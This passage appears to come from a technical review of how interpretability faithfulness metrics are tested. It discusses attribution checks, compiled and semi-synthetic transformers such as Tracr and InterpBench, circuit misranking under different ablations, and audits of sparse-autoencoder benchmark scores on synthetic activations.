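Another failure involved splitting the refusal signal into contributions from each part of the network. The ratio of their sum to the whole signal should be 1, but it was 3.05. The automatic check missed this because it only rejected ratios below 0.90. The error arose because OLMo-3 rescales each block's output before adding it to the running total, and the calculation omitted that step. Including it brought the ratio to 0.9999 and raised the share credited to one type of layer from 0.23 to 0.384. Reblitz-Richardson now also rejects ratios above 1.10. This check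 is unusually reliable because its arithmetic holds whatever the true explanation is. But passing it doesn't show that the split is a good explanation, because the parts of a meaningless split could also add up to the whole.

The other failures include a test in which one very large activation made all random directions look alike, and a comparison made at a layer where one model's answer was already fixed. All six failures come from one research program, which demonstrated each in only one or two of its four models, so it is unclear how common they are elsewhere.

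### What a failure and a pass each license

A failure counts against a metric only if the control worked. CC-SHAP's Analogy scores aren't evidence for or against it while the edits are in doubt, and a yes-or-no metric may score 0.01 because of ties. When the control is sound, a failure is a good reason to stop relying on the metric for that model and that type of explanation. It does not show that the metric would fail on another model, since the results reversed between Qwen and Gemma.

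Passing a control test rules out a fault only to the extent that the test can detect it. Liu and Chen, unusually, measured that extent. Their test flagged a success when out-of-range neurons contributed more than a typical decision's worth of the result. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-route successes when individual neurons went out of range, but at most 2.6 percent when they stayed within it. In the same four models with nothing planted, it flagged at most 0.8 percent of successes from standard interventions. This low figure is good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks don't depend on pathways where individual neurons go out of range, but almost no evidence about pathways where they stay within it.

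The one exception was in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the strongest component of the activations, the test flagged 49 of DAS's 154 successes on subject–verb agreement. They call these only candidates, because the model has no planted pathway to switch off and because later layers may exaggerate the effect by reacting to the clamping.

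## Testing a metric on networks with a known mechanism

Liu and Chen couldn't tell whether the 49 suspicious successes in Qwen were genuine, because nobody knows how an unmodified Qwen handles subject–verb agreement. When researchers know a network's whole mechanism, they can test a metric by comparing its scores for true and false explanations. But the models people understand completely are not much like the ones they want explained. A decision tree is easy to inspect but isn't a neural network. Compiled models are neural networks, but a program writes their weights to carry out a chosen algorithm, which makes them very different from trained networks. Semi-synthetic models are closer to trained networks because they get their weights from gradient descent, under constraints that force them to use a chosen circuit.

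### Attributions from transparent models

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than some threshold, and each result determines the next test. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained trees on 50,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses to predict a number calculated from how many of each shape an image contained. ("XAI" is explainable AI, and "fidelity" is another word for faithfulness.) For the true attribution, they weighted each pixel that the tree tested on the way to its prediction by how well that test had sorted the training images, and gave every other pixel a weight of zero.

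They then scored these attributions with four metrics on 2,000 further images. Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate measure how closely the change in the output follows the importance of the pixels removed. Region Perturbation blacks out regions in order of importance and averages the fall in the output. Infidelity is the squared difference between the change in output the attribution predicts and the actual change. The experiment used one set of images with black backgrounds and another with textured backgrounds.

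| Metric | Assumed perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that none of the metrics is reliable enough for real use. The scores do look bad, but they depend on what counts as a true attribution. Suppose a decision tree first tests whether pixel 7 is bright, and in this image it is black. The prediction may depend heavily on the pixel being dark, but a metric that removes it by painting it black leaves the image unchanged and records no effect. The attribution and the metric are both correct, because the attribution lists the pixels the tree tested and the metric measures what happens when a pixel turns black. The attribution's weights raise a similar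 problem, since they describe how useful a test was across the training set, not how much it mattered for this image. A true attribution also need not score exactly 1 on Region Perturbation, because the score depends on how far the output can fall for that image.

The test also lacks false explanations, so a metric that returned 1 for everything would pass. A metric that gave 0.79 to true attributions and 0.3 to false ones would fail, even though it would be very useful for choosing between them.

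*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines true importance by removing parts of an image. It starts from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds with six parts, including a beak, wings and a tail. The software can redraw a bird without its wings and fill in the background behind them. The true importance of the wings is then f(x) − f(x without wings), where f is the trained network's output. Some birds in the training set also lack parts, so the network has seen such images before. This answers Zhao and Aletras's worry that a model may respond unusually to an input with missing pieces.

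Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to silhouettes, to time series made by tracing a bird's outline, and to tables with three numbers per row. For the tables, the intervention lowers one number by 0.01. They tested attribution methods rather than metrics, but their results on tables show how much a method's score depends on how the true explanation is defined. Plain gradients scored 0.98 on a similarity measure where 1 is perfect, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.64 and KernelSHAP 0.60. A gradient is the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in an input, which is almost what the intervention measures. The other two methods, as configured in this study, compare the input with one in which the numbers are zero.

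These can be very different quantities. The network had to learn whether this total exceeds 0.6:

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the first term contributes 0.5 and the second about 0.18. But the first term is at its peak, so lowering x₁ by 0.01 reduces the total by only 0.00006, while lowering x₂ by the same amount reduces it by 0.0028. So x₂ matters about 45 times as much as x₁ under the small-step definition, but x₁ matters nearly three times as much as x₂ when each is compared with zero. A low score for KernelSHAP may therefore mean only that it uses a different definition of importance from the one it is scored against. For the same reason, a metric that removed one part at a time and recorded the change in the output would score well on the birds, because the framework defines the truth that way.

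### Programs compiled into weights

A transformer, the type of network used in current language models, is made of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes one position at a time. The heads and MLPs read from a shared running total, the residual stream, and add their results to it. Researchers often describe a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs, with connections from each component to every later one.

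Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program has to be in RASP, a language whose operations match things that a transformer can do. For example, the program X-Proportion reports, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are "x":

1. Mark each character 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't.
2. At each position, select all positions up to that one.
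3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

The first step operates on one position at a time, so Tracr implements it as an MLP. The other two combine information from several positions, so Tracr implements them as an attention head. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream, then sets the weights so that each component reads the variables it needs and writes its result where later components can read it. No weights are trained, and the source code fully describes what the network does.

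A compiled model differs from a trained network in ways that matter for testing metrics. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and that the task uses only a small part of the activations. No features are in superposition, the overlapping arrangement that lets a trained network store more features than it has dimensions. A method could find the true circuit in a compiled model by listing the components with nonzero weights. On a trained network, where almost every weight is nonzero, the same method would return the whole network. Tracr's developers tried compressing the residual stream to make the models more realistic, but components that were entirely zero stayed zero.

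Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that even in a compiled model, which circuit is correct depends on the ablation method. The X-Proportion model has a direct connection from the input to the attention head in the second layer. The head uses this connection only to get each character's position, so that it can select the earlier characters. Zero ablation removes the positions and the head stops working, so by this test the connection belongs in the circuit. Resampling replaces the signal with its value on another text, where the positions are the same. The output doesn't change, so under resampling the connection isn't part of the circuit.

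The reference circuit used to test ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, included the connection. ACDC works backward from the output, resampling one connection at a time and discarding those that make little difference. It failed to recover the full reference circuit, as did two other methods based on resampling. Miller and colleagues removed the connections that matter only under zero ablation from the reference, and adapted the other two methods to score connections directly. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. Someone testing a metric could make the same mistake by faulting a resampling metric for giving a full score to a circuit without the position signal.

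The choice of ablation also matters in trained models. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). "Interpretability in the Wild" described a circuit for this task and reported that it preserved 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name when the outputs of whole components were replaced with averages. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced individual connections, at the same positions in the text, the median score rose well above 100 percent. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, and the result depended on whether the average was taken before or after calculating the percentages.

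Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts also depends on the ablation. Zero ablation is suitable if the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict that a name comes next, and mean ablation is better if that is part of the background. This is reasonable, and it means that a metric's score for a circuit can't be right or wrong until someone has said what the circuit is meant to explain.

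### Training a network around a chosen circuit

Gupta and colleagues built the InterpBench benchmark to try to keep the known circuit while getting rid of the strange weights. It consists of 86 small transformers, each based on a blueprint. 85 of the blueprints are models compiled by Tracr, and the last is a simplified version of the IOI circuit. For each blueprint, the researchers set up a new transformer with some spare attention heads, chose which of its components should play the role of each blueprint component, and trained it by gradient descent.

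The training relies on interchange interventions, another name for resampling. Write swap(M, b, s, V) for the output of model M on a base input b when component V takes its value from a second input s, called the source. Let H be the blueprint, L the network in training, and y(b) the correct output for b. Training then reduces three losses:

- The behavior loss compares L(b) with y(b), so that the network learns the task.
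- The alignment loss compares swap(H, b, s, V) with swap(L, b, s, V′), where V′ is the part of L that stands for V. The network and the blueprint should respond to the same swap in the same way.
- The strictness loss compares y(b) with swap(L, b, s, U), where U is a part of L that stands for nothing in the blueprint. Swapping it should leave the answer correct.

Earlier work had used the first two. An example shows why Gupta and colleagues added the third. Suppose a blueprint computes 3x and then adds 2, and the trained network sums three components, a = 3x, b = x + 2 and c = −x. Only a corresponds to a step in the blueprint, but the sum is 3x + 2, which is the correct output. The table shows what happens for the input x = 1 when components take their values from x = 5.

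| Components swapped | a | b | c | Output | Output required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| a | 15 | 3 | −1 | 17 | 17 |
| b | 3 | 7 | −1 | 9 | 5 |
| c | 3 | 3 | −5 | 1 | 5 |
| b and c | 3 | 7 | −5 | 5 | 5 |

The behavior loss is zero because the answers are right. The alignment loss is also zero, because swapping a gives 17, as it does in the blueprint. This loss doesn't test swaps of b or c, so it doesn't detect that both respond to x. The strictness loss is positive because swapping b alone gives 9 instead of 5. The last row shows a problem with a common way to score a circuit, which is to resample everything outside it at once. If b and c take their values from the same source, their errors cancel and the circuit {a} gets a perfect score, even though b and c depend on the input.

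To satisfy the strictness loss, b and c must not vary with x, but they don't have to be zero. Training could produce b = 2 and c = 0, or b = 5 and c = −3. Swapping either component's value then has no effect on the output, but setting b to zero does. In the second case, it changes the output at x = 1 from 5 to 0.

Something similar seems to happen in the trained networks. Gupta and colleagues trained each network until it passed every alignment and strictness check on held-out data. A closer look at the 16 main models and the IOI model showed that swapping a component outside the circuit changed the answer at most 9 percent of the time, and for most components it never did. In models trained without the strictness loss, such components often had large effects. Mean ablation gave similar results to swapping, but under zero ablation some components outside the circuit had large effects. In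 one model, zeroing such a component changed the answer a median of 75 percent of the time. In another, zeroing the only component inside the circuit had no effect, while zeroing some components outside it did.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, but also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Most of the components outside the circuits that had large effects varied little between inputs. As in the example of b = 5, they supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on. It is debatable whether such a constant is part of the mechanism, as it was for the positions of characters in X-Proportion. The strictness loss is based on resampling, which does not count the constant as part of the mechanism.

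### How realistic the trained networks are

To check how realistic the semi-synthetic models were, Gupta and colleagues compared three versions of the same model: compiled, semi-synthetic, and trained on the task in the ordinary way. They ran ACDC on each at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated whatever it rejected, and recorded the accuracy. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the semi-synthetic models' accuracy followed the ordinarily trained models' more closely than the compiled models' did. In the example the researchers plotted, the semi-synthetic model's weights also had a similar distribution to the ordinarily trained model's.

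This is good evidence that semi-synthetic models are more realistic than compiled ones. But the ordinary models in the comparison were tiny networks trained on a single toy task, so it is weak evidence about language models. Models trained without the strictness loss correlated slightly better with the ordinary ones than models trained with it, but the difference was too small for firm conclusions. The semi-synthetic networks also have too few features to test SAEs, because each performs only one task.

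Gupta and colleagues also found that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until every check was perfect. This would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they might not have on other networks. The researchers regard InterpBench as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that can't find circuits here won't find them in large language models. The small gradients are a reason to doubt this, since a method could fail on InterpBench because of how the networks were trained.

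### Recovering the known circuits

Gupta and colleagues used models with known circuits to compare methods for finding circuits. They scored each method by how well it ranked the true connections above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what a random ranking would get. On the 16 main models, ACDC did significantly better (p ≈ 0.0004) than node-level subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components it can switch off. Earlier comparisons, based mainly on circuits that people had found by hand, had rated the two methods about equal.

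Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, repeated the comparison on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. ACDC again scored best, with a median of 0.979 against 0.848. They also found that, of the 84 benchmark models they considered, one was defective and 48 had the same circuits as 8 others. A method or metric that does well on all 86 models in the benchmark has therefore passed many fewer than 86 separate tests.

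They also scored the same methods in two ways, which makes their results relevant to faithfulness metrics. Average precision measures how well a method picks out the true connections, so it requires the known circuit. Circuit–model distance can be computed without the known circuit. It measures how far the resulting behavior is from the full model's as more of a method's top-ranked connections are kept and the rest are resampled. They developed one of the methods, graph circuit learning, which trains a network to recognize circuits from examples, and adapted another, PGExplainer, from existing work. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection, and EAP-IG averages these gradients over several steps.

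| Method | Average precision (higher is better) | Circuit–model distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.615 | 0.054 |
| ACDC | 0.581 | 0.043 |
| PGExplainer (adapted) | 0.553 | 0.105 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.509 | 0.047 |
| Graph circuit learning | 0.489 | 0.179 |
| EAP | 0.487 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.352 | 0.138 |

The two rankings agree moderately well, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. EAP-IG and ACDC are in the top three on both. Node-level subnetwork probing is the worst at finding the true connections but beats two other methods on distance. Tan and colleagues explain that a set of connections can preserve behavior without containing the known circuit's connections. Subnetwork probing looks for masks that preserve behavior, so it has an advantage on a metric based on behavior. These results are averages over 16 models, so they don't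 show how often the metric would choose the wrong one of two particular circuits.

### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed that question in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither could score higher by keeping more of the network. Ten of their fourteen tasks came from InterpBench. The other four were IOI, Greater-Than (completing a year range with a later year), Acronym (spelling out an acronym) and Docstring (completing the documentation of a Python function), whose circuits earlier researchers had found in pretrained models. The first three use GPT-2 small, and Docstring uses a four-layer attention-only model.

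For each circuit S they computed two scores. The faithfulness score F is based on 100 prompts. It replaces the signals on all connections outside S and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The behavior score Q uses 100 different prompts. It always resamples the outside signals, and records how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. (For Greater-Than, it records how often the predicted year is later than the first.) Call the circuit with the higher Q the better one, B, and the other the worse one, W. F misranks the pair when

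Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Ties don't count as misrankings but remain in the total.

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues generated the circuits by random edits so that no misranking could be caused by a search method. Each edit started from the known or published circuit, removed some of its connections (or heads, for Acronym), and added the same number from outside it. The edits ranged from a single swap to 75 percent of the circuit. On Greater-Than, F misranked 4.4 percent of the pairs of edited circuits under resampling and 53.4 percent under zero ablation. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit with the higher F gave a correct year about 26 percentage points less often.

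The shares below come from their counts of misranked pairs across all tasks. The large-loss columns include only pairs in which W's behavior score was at least five percentage points below B's.

| Replacement for outside signals | Pretrained models: misranked | Pretrained models: large loss | InterpBench: misranked | InterpBench: large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 5.7% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
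| Mean | 15.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% | 33.2% | 23.2% |

F rarely makes a serious mistake on these circuits under resampling, but under zero ablation it does so in more than a fifth of all pairs. Two other scores, based on differences in logits (the model's raw scores for each answer) and in probabilities, also misranked pairs. In about 4 percent of all comparisons on the pretrained models, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher.

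Comparisons with the original circuits are especially informative on InterpBench because those circuits are the known mechanisms. On one task, 72 percent of the edited circuits had a higher F than the known circuit under zero ablation, even though their behavior was worse by 61 points on average. Under resampling, the figure was 1 percent. On another task, F never misranked the known circuit against an edited one, but it misranked up to 18 percent of the pairs of edited circuits. A metric can therefore score the true explanation highest and still rank imperfect explanations in the wrong order.

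The second experiment used circuits from four automatic methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and subnetwork probing on connections. Each method ran 30 times per task, and Geng and colleagues compared only circuits that the same method had found for the same task. The table gives the share of pairs misranked on the pretrained models and, in brackets, the average loss in percentage points.

| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
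|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Under resampling, the misranking rates of 13.2 to 24.4 percent are several times higher than for the edited circuits, probably because circuits from the same method are closer in quality. The losses are correspondingly small. On most of these tasks, Q is computed from 300 answers per circuit (100 prompts with three replacement signals each), so a loss of one or two points is three to six answers. With different prompts, the ranking by Q might reverse for many of these pairs. The rates are good evidence that F can't reliably separate nearly equal circuits, but weak evidence that researchers who rely on it will choose much worse ones.

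### Restoring the surroundings

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still run during the test, but some of their inputs have been replaced. They may then compute something they would never compute in the full model, and this may affect one circuit less than another for reasons unrelated to which is closer to the mechanism.

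To test this idea, they selected 100 pairs from the second experiment that had a loss of at least half a point and were misranked on both sets of prompts. Half of the pairs came from resampling, a quarter from mean ablation and a quarter from zero ablation. For each pair, they restored the full model's signals to some of the outside connections, left the rest of the test unchanged, and computed F again. They tried ten random selections of connections at each of five sizes. A selection counted as a repair only if it reversed the ranking on both the prompts used for the search and the held-out prompts.

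Restoring groups of connections repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 from resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the groups was enough, and these were typically the inputs to a single component. So the ranking of two circuits can depend on a few signals that are in neither circuit.

It is less clear whether the experiment also shows that the original rankings were wrong because of distortion. With up to 50 attempts per pair, a search has many chances to find something that changes the result, and restoring 80 percent of the groups brings both circuits close to the full model. The figure of 96 needs to be compared with how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking. If it did so nearly as often, the experiment would show that rankings are fragile, but not that restoring signals makes them more accurate. The held-out prompts help to rule out chance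 repairs but don't provide this comparison. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a restored signal may give a circuit information that it couldn't have computed itself, and they offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not as a better metric.

### Two circularities

F and Q are both scores, and neither compares a circuit with the mechanism, so F isn't necessarily wrong when they disagree. Geng and colleagues note that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without recovering how the model gets them. Q is based on resampling, so F replaces signals the same way as Q under resampling but not under zero ablation. The rise on Greater-Than from 4.4 to 53.4 percent is therefore partly a disagreement between two ablations. X-Proportion showed that two ablations can require different circuits without either being wrong.

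Even when both use resampling, F measures how close a circuit's probabilities are to the full model's, while Q measures whether the circuit chooses the same answer. Suppose the full model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. One circuit gives 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives 0.90 and 0.10. The first has a divergence of only 0.0008 but fails on Q because it chooses the other answer. The second has a divergence of 0.49 but passes because it chooses the same answer. F ranks the first circuit higher, and most people would probably agree. This may explain some of the misrankings, but it is less likely to explain those where the circuits' rates of matching the full model's answer differ by 20 or 30 percentage points over 100 prompts.

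For the four pretrained models, no more reliable reference is available. The published Docstring circuit matched its model's answers only 34 percent of the time, and some of the automatic methods found better circuits. In GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the published IOI circuit affect the answer more than some inside it.

InterpBench trains networks with known circuits until swaps inside the circuit have the right effects and swaps outside it have none. Resampling metrics use the same kind of intervention, so this training favors them over zero ablation. The training also allows components outside the circuit to supply constants. Zero ablation deletes these constants, so it can give the known circuit a poor score even when nothing is wrong with the circuit. InterpBench is therefore a fair place to compare two resampling metrics, or two methods for finding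 circuits, but not to decide between resampling and zero ablation.

The circularity is only partial. The researchers chose each circuit before training and certified it by swapping one component or group at a time, whereas a metric usually replaces everything outside the circuit at once. A metric can therefore still fail on InterpBench, as the misrankings under resampling show. A compiled model avoids the circularity entirely, because its program fixes the mechanism without any intervention. But the program doesn't determine whether a connection that carries the same information on every input should count as part of the circuit, and metrics that treat such connections differently will disagree even when every weight is known.

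## Testing feature metrics on synthetic activations

InterpBench's single-task networks have too few features to test SAEs. Language models may have millions, but nobody has a list of the true ones to compare with an SAE's features. Researchers instead rely on proxy scores, such as how closely an SAE reconstructs the activations or how well a few of its features identify French text. SAEBench, a suite that Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, collects the most common of these scores. New SAE designs are often accepted because of small gains on them, so a misleading score can misdirect later work.

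Good reconstruction, for example, doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. Besides their random baselines on Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,200 features on synthetic activations made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when all true features were equally common, two popular types of SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but found only 3 of the directions (to within a cosine of 0.8). This suggests that the near-tie on Gemma may be partly due to the SAEs and not only to the benchmarks. But the result depends heavily on the SAE's design, since another type recovered 99.9 percent of the directions in the same setting.

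### A synthetic model with 16,384 features

Random directions that are all equally common make a crude stand-in for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a more realistic one with 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. So many directions can't all be perpendicular, and on average each has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbor. An activation is drawn as follows:

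1. Choose which features are active. The probabilities range from 40 percent for the most common feature to 0.05 percent for the rarest, and some features tend to occur together.
2. Switch off any feature whose parent is inactive. If several children of one parent are active, keep one at random.
3. Give each remaining feature a strength, typically 4 or 5, and adjust each child's strength to that of its parent.
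4. Multiply each direction by its feature's strength and add up the results, plus a constant.

In symbols, the activation is

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + ... + c₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄ + b

where dᵢ is a feature's direction, cᵢ is its strength (zero for most features) and b is the constant. About 34 features are active at a time.

The hierarchy in step 2 imitates nested categories, such as golden retriever, dog and animal. It consists of 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. This gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features per tree and 10,880 in total. Hierarchies are hard for SAEs because SAEs are trained to activate few features at a time. An SAE can activate one fewer by building the "dog" direction into its "golden retriever" feature and leaving its "dog" feature off for retrievers.

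Two scores compare an SAE's features with the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well their directions match. It pairs each SAE direction with a different true direction, choosing the pairs that give the highest average cosine, and reports that average. F1 measures whether an SAE feature is active at the right times. It combines precision, the share of the SAE feature's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the true feature's occurrences on which the SAE feature is active. Suppose an SAE feature points exactly along the true "dog" direction but is active for all 100 dogs in the data and also for 100 cats. Its cosine with the true direction is 1, but its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is only 0.67.

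Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the model. The best design they tried was the Matryoshka SAE, whose first features are trained to reconstruct the activation by themselves so that they learn the most general concepts. Its F1 peaked at about 0.88. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations with the true labels, reached 0.97, so the activations contained enough information for a higher score. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select their features one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. Increasing the overlap between the true directions made these SAEs reconstruct the activations even better but recover the features less well.

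### Three SAEBench scores

Most of SAEBench's other scores involve probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of SAEBench's evaluations, three of which can run on synthetic data.

Sparse probing tests whether a concept is concentrated in a few SAE features. To test for French, it selects the features, perhaps five, that best distinguish French text from other text and trains a probe on only those. The score is the probe's accuracy on new text. A variant called sae-probes does the same with 113 datasets instead of 5.

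Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether removing one concept leaves related ones intact. Given biographies of people in four professions, it trains a probe for each profession and removes the SAE features that matter most to one of them, such as the nurse probe. The score for nurses is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other three. If the nurse probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 2, the score is 0.18. The overall TPP score is the average over the four professions.

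Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every nurse a woman, a probe for profession can succeed by detecting gender. SCR removes the SAE features most associated with gender and tests the probe on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If removing features raises accuracy from 60 to 75 percent and an unbiased probe gets 90 percent, SCR is 0.5. The standard setting for SCR and TPP is to remove 10 features.

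### Repeat runs and change over training

The audit's first test needs no ground truth. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. Sae-probes with five features averaged 0.800 (standard deviation 0.002), SCR averaged 0.174 (0.008), and TPP at its standard setting averaged 0.025 (0.010). TPP was the noisiest of the three, and by Chanin's formula, two SAEs would need TPP scores about 0.04 apart, more than the average score, for a single run of each to distinguish them.

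Chanin then trained four very different SAEs on Gemma and scored them at 28 checkpoints each. Sparse probing scores improved with training. SCR scores fell in all four SAEs when the metric removed 50 or more features, and in two of them at its standard setting. Chanin takes a steady decline as a sign that a metric reflects something other than quality. This assumes that training improves the features, but training optimizes reconstruction, and matching pursuit shows that reconstruction can improve without better features. The TPP results are a problem even without this assumption. In all four SAEs, TPP scores rose over training when the metric removed 10 or fewer features and fell when it removed 50 or more, and at most one of these trends can reflect overall quality.

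The differences that researchers usually want to detect are much smaller. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, using three seeds for each. Of 34 scores, only seven distinguished the versions reliably, and four of those measured reconstruction. Rankings from different metrics had an average correlation of +0.44 for the four very different SAEs but only +0.08 for the four similar ones. This low agreement means that choosing the best version from one run on one metric mostly reflects noise. It doesn't show that every metric is wrong, since the four versions may be almost equally good.

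### Comparison with the true features

A metric could be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built synthetic versions of the tasks. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether a combination such as "feature 12 and feature 123, or else feature 1,037" holds. The combinations account for human concepts that match no single feature. For example, a model might represent the letter L with separate features for the capital and lowercase forms. For TPP, four child features of one parent feature replaced the four professions.

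The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the SAEs' direction match (MCC). A correlation of +1 would mean the metric ranks the 35 SAEs in the right order, and −1 that it ranks them in reverse.

| Metric | Features used or removed | Correlation with direction match |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 / 4 / 16 | +0.70 / +0.76 / +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 1 / 4 / 16 | +0.48 / +0.68 / +0.87 |
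| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / +0.46 / +0.60 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | +0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

Sparse probing does well here, but it has trouble distinguishing between SAEs when scores are near the maximum. With 16 features, almost every SAE identified single features with over 99 percent accuracy, while their direction match varied from 0.56 to 0.79.

At its standard setting, TPP's correlation is near zero, and its correlation with F1 is −0.69. It tracked direction match better (+0.42) on features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn, which Chanin had included as a negative control. Shi and colleagues also criticize TPP for using the same probes to select the features to remove and to measure the effect of removing them.

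With 500 features removed, SCR tends to score the worse SAEs higher. A possible reason, which Chanin's experiments don't test, is that a good SAE represents gender with only a few features, so most of the 500 deletions damage something else. In a poor SAE that spreads gender over hundreds of features, more of the deletions would be useful.

Chanin also built an oracle SAE with 4,096 of the true directions and the exact strength of each of those features, so its MCC and F1 are both 1. At SCR's standard setting, the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though SCR's correlation across the trained SAEs was +0.65. A metric can therefore rank imperfect explanations fairly well and still score some of them above the true one.

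### What the degraded controls reveal

The audit also included deliberately damaged SAEs. One had random weights, with its threshold adjusted so that the usual number of features was active. Another kept its encoder but had its decoder directions shuffled, so that each feature was active at the usual times but pointed in the wrong direction. Chanin made both from an SAE for Gemma as well, which allowed a test of two evaluations that need a real language model:

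- Automated interpretation has one language model describe each SAE feature and another predict, from the description, which new texts will activate it.
- RAVEL tests whether editing SAE features can change the model's answer about one property of a city, such as its country, without changing its answers about other properties.

| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
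| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretation use only the encoder, so they can't detect wrong directions. Sparse probing's correlation of +0.87 with direction match must therefore be indirect, arising because ordinarily trained SAEs with good encoders also tend to have good directions. A new design that improved the encoder but not the directions would break this link, and sparse probing wouldn't detect the problem. SCR easily detects the shuffled directions, despite its other faults.

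As with the earlier random baselines, a respectable score can mean little, since an SAE that has learned nothing gets 0.74 on sparse probing.

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the scores tested apart from reconstruction. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which appeared six months after the audit, still reports both SCR and TPP. The case against SCR is strong because the oracle result doesn't depend on noise or on assumptions about training. The advice to rely on sae-probes needs qualifying because the score doesn't measure directions.

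### Changing the synthetic model

Nobody knows how common or how strong the features of a real language model are, so SynthSAEBench's settings are partly guesswork. Chanin repeated the ground-truth test on three variants of these settings. At SCR's standard setting, its correlation with direction match was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more, +0.30 when features were half as common, and −0.10 when they were 1.5 times as common. Chanin concludes that SCR can fail on a reasonable synthetic model.

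That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs and one seed. With five SAEs, a correlation of +0.90 means that the ranking has one pair of neighboring SAEs in the wrong order, and random rankings would produce correlations with a standard deviation of 0.5. Some of the difference between +0.90 and −0.10 is probably due to chance.

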